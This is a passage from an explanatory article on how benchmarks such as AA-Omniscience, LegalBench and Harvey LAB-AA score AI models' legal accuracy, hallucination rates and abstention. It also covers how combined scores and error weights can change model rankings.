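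This is fairly good news for developers, who can often change a model's willingness to answer with a threshold or, as Li and Gu found, with two sentences of instructions. It helps the dry cleaner less, because she gets whatever level of caution the developer chose and can't tell from an accuracy score what that level is.

### AA-Omniscience

In the court holdings test, models could compare the candidate answers with a passage in front of them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on memory alone, across a much wider range of subjects. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law. The team works for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed any that were ambiguous or too easy.

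Each question has a short, exact answer. One is which 2020 Privy Council case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. Another is which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas case. The correct answer is Faulkner County, and a sample wrong answer is Polk County. Law questions, unlike those in most of the other fields, may also refer to particular sections of a statute.

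The models get no documents or search tools, and they are instructed to make clear when they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A grading model then labels each reply correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Hedged guesses count as not attempted. In one sample reply, the model says it doesn't know who first proposed a certain thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reply neither gains nor loses points, even though Ginet is the right answer.

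The main score, the Omniscience Index, subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

It runs from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns. In the terms used earlier, this is a confidence target of 50%, although the instructions don't tell the model so. A second measure, the hallucination rate, covers only the questions the model failed to get right:

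hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures roughly how often a model answers when it can't answer correctly. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model gets wrong or declines, not by all questions. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 6 incorrectly, and declines 4, while another answers 20 correctly and 24 incorrectly, and declines 56. The first has a hallucination rate of 60% (6 of 10) and the second 30% (24 of 80), yet the second gives four times as many wrong answers.

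When the test came out in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% and GPT-5 had one of 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 about 49. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% correctly but had the best index, 4.8, because it guessed less. Larger open models were more accurate but did not consistently guess less. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so an overall score is a poor substitute for a score on legal questions.

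### Current models

The company has since revised the question set. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. It drops the 600 public questions and those that had become too easy, corrects some faulty ones and adds new ones. The index is now called the Net Score, and its results are not comparable with those from the first version.

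The two models that Artificial Analysis ranks highest for accuracy still give wrong answers, instead of declining, to more than half of the questions they don't get right. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy (79%) and Net Score (67). The difference between those figures means that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, out of the 21% it doesn't get right, which is a hallucination rate of about 57%. In an article of 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy and reports a hallucination rate of 59%.

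Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right, so Carbon must have given wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable's share or less. It also got fewer questions right than Fable. Versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places on Net Score, and the lowest of them scored 64, so Carbon can't have got more than about two thirds of the questions right.

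However, a model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, by declining to answer nearly every question. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

These results differ from those on court holdings, where the more accurate models were usually better at avoiding wrong options. One reason may be that when the correct holding is missing, a model can check the options against the passage and find that none fits, but it has no similar check for a fact missing from its memory. The measures also differ. As a model's knowledge grows, the questions it still misses become harder and more obscure, and it may fail to identify them as questions it can't answer.

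A new version of a model can also give both more right answers and more wrong ones than its predecessor. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. These figures imply about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, which cancel out in the index, so the two models' scores were level. Under a penalty of three points for a wrong answer, which fits someone who should answer only when more than 75% sure, Fable 5.1 would score 3.6 points lower.

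### When accuracy is nearly tied

LegalBench, the collection of legal tests that Xiao and Cai audited, reports only accuracy. In the standings of 1 October 2026 on Vals AI's *LegalBench* page, the top three were these:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.30% |

The top ten were within 1.7 points of each other. Even with 10,000 independent questions, each score would have a standard error of about 0.3 points, which is more than the gap between first and third. Faulty reference answers of the kind Xiao and Cai found make the ranking even less certain.

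A buyer can't choose between these models on accuracy, but their behaviour may still differ. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are 0.05 points apart on LegalBench but nine points apart in hallucination rate on the first version of AA-Omniscience. A high rank on LegalBench also doesn't mean that a model abstains well. Gemini 3.8 Flash came seventh with 86.99%, but it chose a wrong holding on 37.8% of Demir's questions when the right one was missing.

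### Two research tools with the same hallucination rate

An older comparison shows that a single error rate can mislead as badly as accuracy. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford graded responses from commercial legal research tools by hand as correct, incomplete (which included refusals) or hallucinated. They found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, the range Demir quotes.

The tools Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI were both near the bottom of that range, at about 17%. But Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the queries correctly, whereas Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60%, so it could have answered at most 23% correctly. Among responses that were either correct or hallucinated, about 79% of Lexis+ AI's were correct, compared with at most 58% of Ask Practical Law AI's.

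The two tools had similar hallucination rates, but one kept its rate down by leaving most queries unresolved, and it was less reliable than the other when it did give a definite answer. A buyer who compared only hallucination rates would have thought them equally safe. Both products have changed since 2024, so the figures are of historical interest, but a single published error rate could mislead buyers about any tool in the same way.

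### One combined score or several

The main argument for a single score is that developers work towards a leaderboard's headline score, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to penalise wrong answers. Separate figures also let more than one developer claim to be the best, as in AA-Omniscience, where Anthropic can point to accuracy and Google to the hallucination rate. A developer can easily improve either figure while making the other worse, by having its model guess more or decline more, and a combined score makes that harder.

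The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA doesn't just subtract points for a material hallucination, but scores the whole task zero, however good the rest of the work is. Models prepare documents for 120 legal tasks supplied by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, and three model judges check each document against a list of criteria. Artificial Analysis publishes the result as one headline figure. The zero-score rule suits work that someone will file with a court, because one invented case can discredit the whole filing.

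Somebody has to choose the weights in a combined score, and the choice can change how models rank. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 36 on their original index, and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0.

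Artificial Analysis combines the same results in two reasonable ways that could rank models differently. Its Net Score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Its overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 100%, a weight of 5%. Fable 5.2 earns about 10 of those 15 points. Gemini 4 Carbon has a lower Net Score than Fable, but would earn more of those points if it got just over half of the questions right.

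The mix of questions matters too, as it did for the Korean policy reports, where ten unanswerable questions were enough to change the ranking of the systems. Demir argues for reporting the full trade-off because a person drafting a first motion without a lawyer and a firm filing an appeal face different stakes. On this view, the lawyer or firm using a tool should decide how much risk to accept, not the company selling it.

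The next table gives errors per 100 questions for the four best models in Demir's results, then each model's weighted error total when one wrong citation counts as much as k unnecessary reviews. Using a single fixed weight would hide how these totals change with k.

| Model | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 5 | Cost if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.7 | 2.9 | 21.6 | 96 | 190 |
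| d1-ultra | 19.9 | 6.5 | 26.4 | 106 | 205 |
| pplx-decider | 25.7 | 1.2 | 26.9 | 130 | 258 |
| Jev | 18.1 | 18.0 | 36.1 | 109 | 199 |

Gemini has the lowest weighted error in all three columns, so a buyer willing to pay for it need not decide how to weight the two errors. The order of the other models depends on k, the number of times worse a wrong citation is than the other error. Jev is fourth when k is 1, third when it is 5 and second when it is 10. It overtakes pplx-decider at a k of about 2.2 and d1-ultra at about 6.5. A leaderboard that fixed k at 1 would rank Jev below both, even though it would suit a cautious firm better than either.

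The two approaches are compatible because readers can calculate a combined score from the separate counts, though they can't recover the counts from the score alone. Demir asks evaluators of legal tools to report two error rates alongside accuracy, namely how often a tool cites an authority when none fits and how often it declines when a suitable one exists. If the number of questions of each kind were also reported, a law firm and the dry cleaner could each apply their own weights. A leaderboard could still rank models by one score if it stated the penalty and showed whether the order held at other penalties.

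Weighting the scores differently cannot make up for behaviour that a test leaves out. Jackson and colleagues removed ambiguous questions so that each remaining one would have a single right answer, and each holding in Demir's test either is or is not the one the court gave. Questions like these never give a model reason to report that two courts disagree, so neither accuracy nor any of these other scores measures whether it would.
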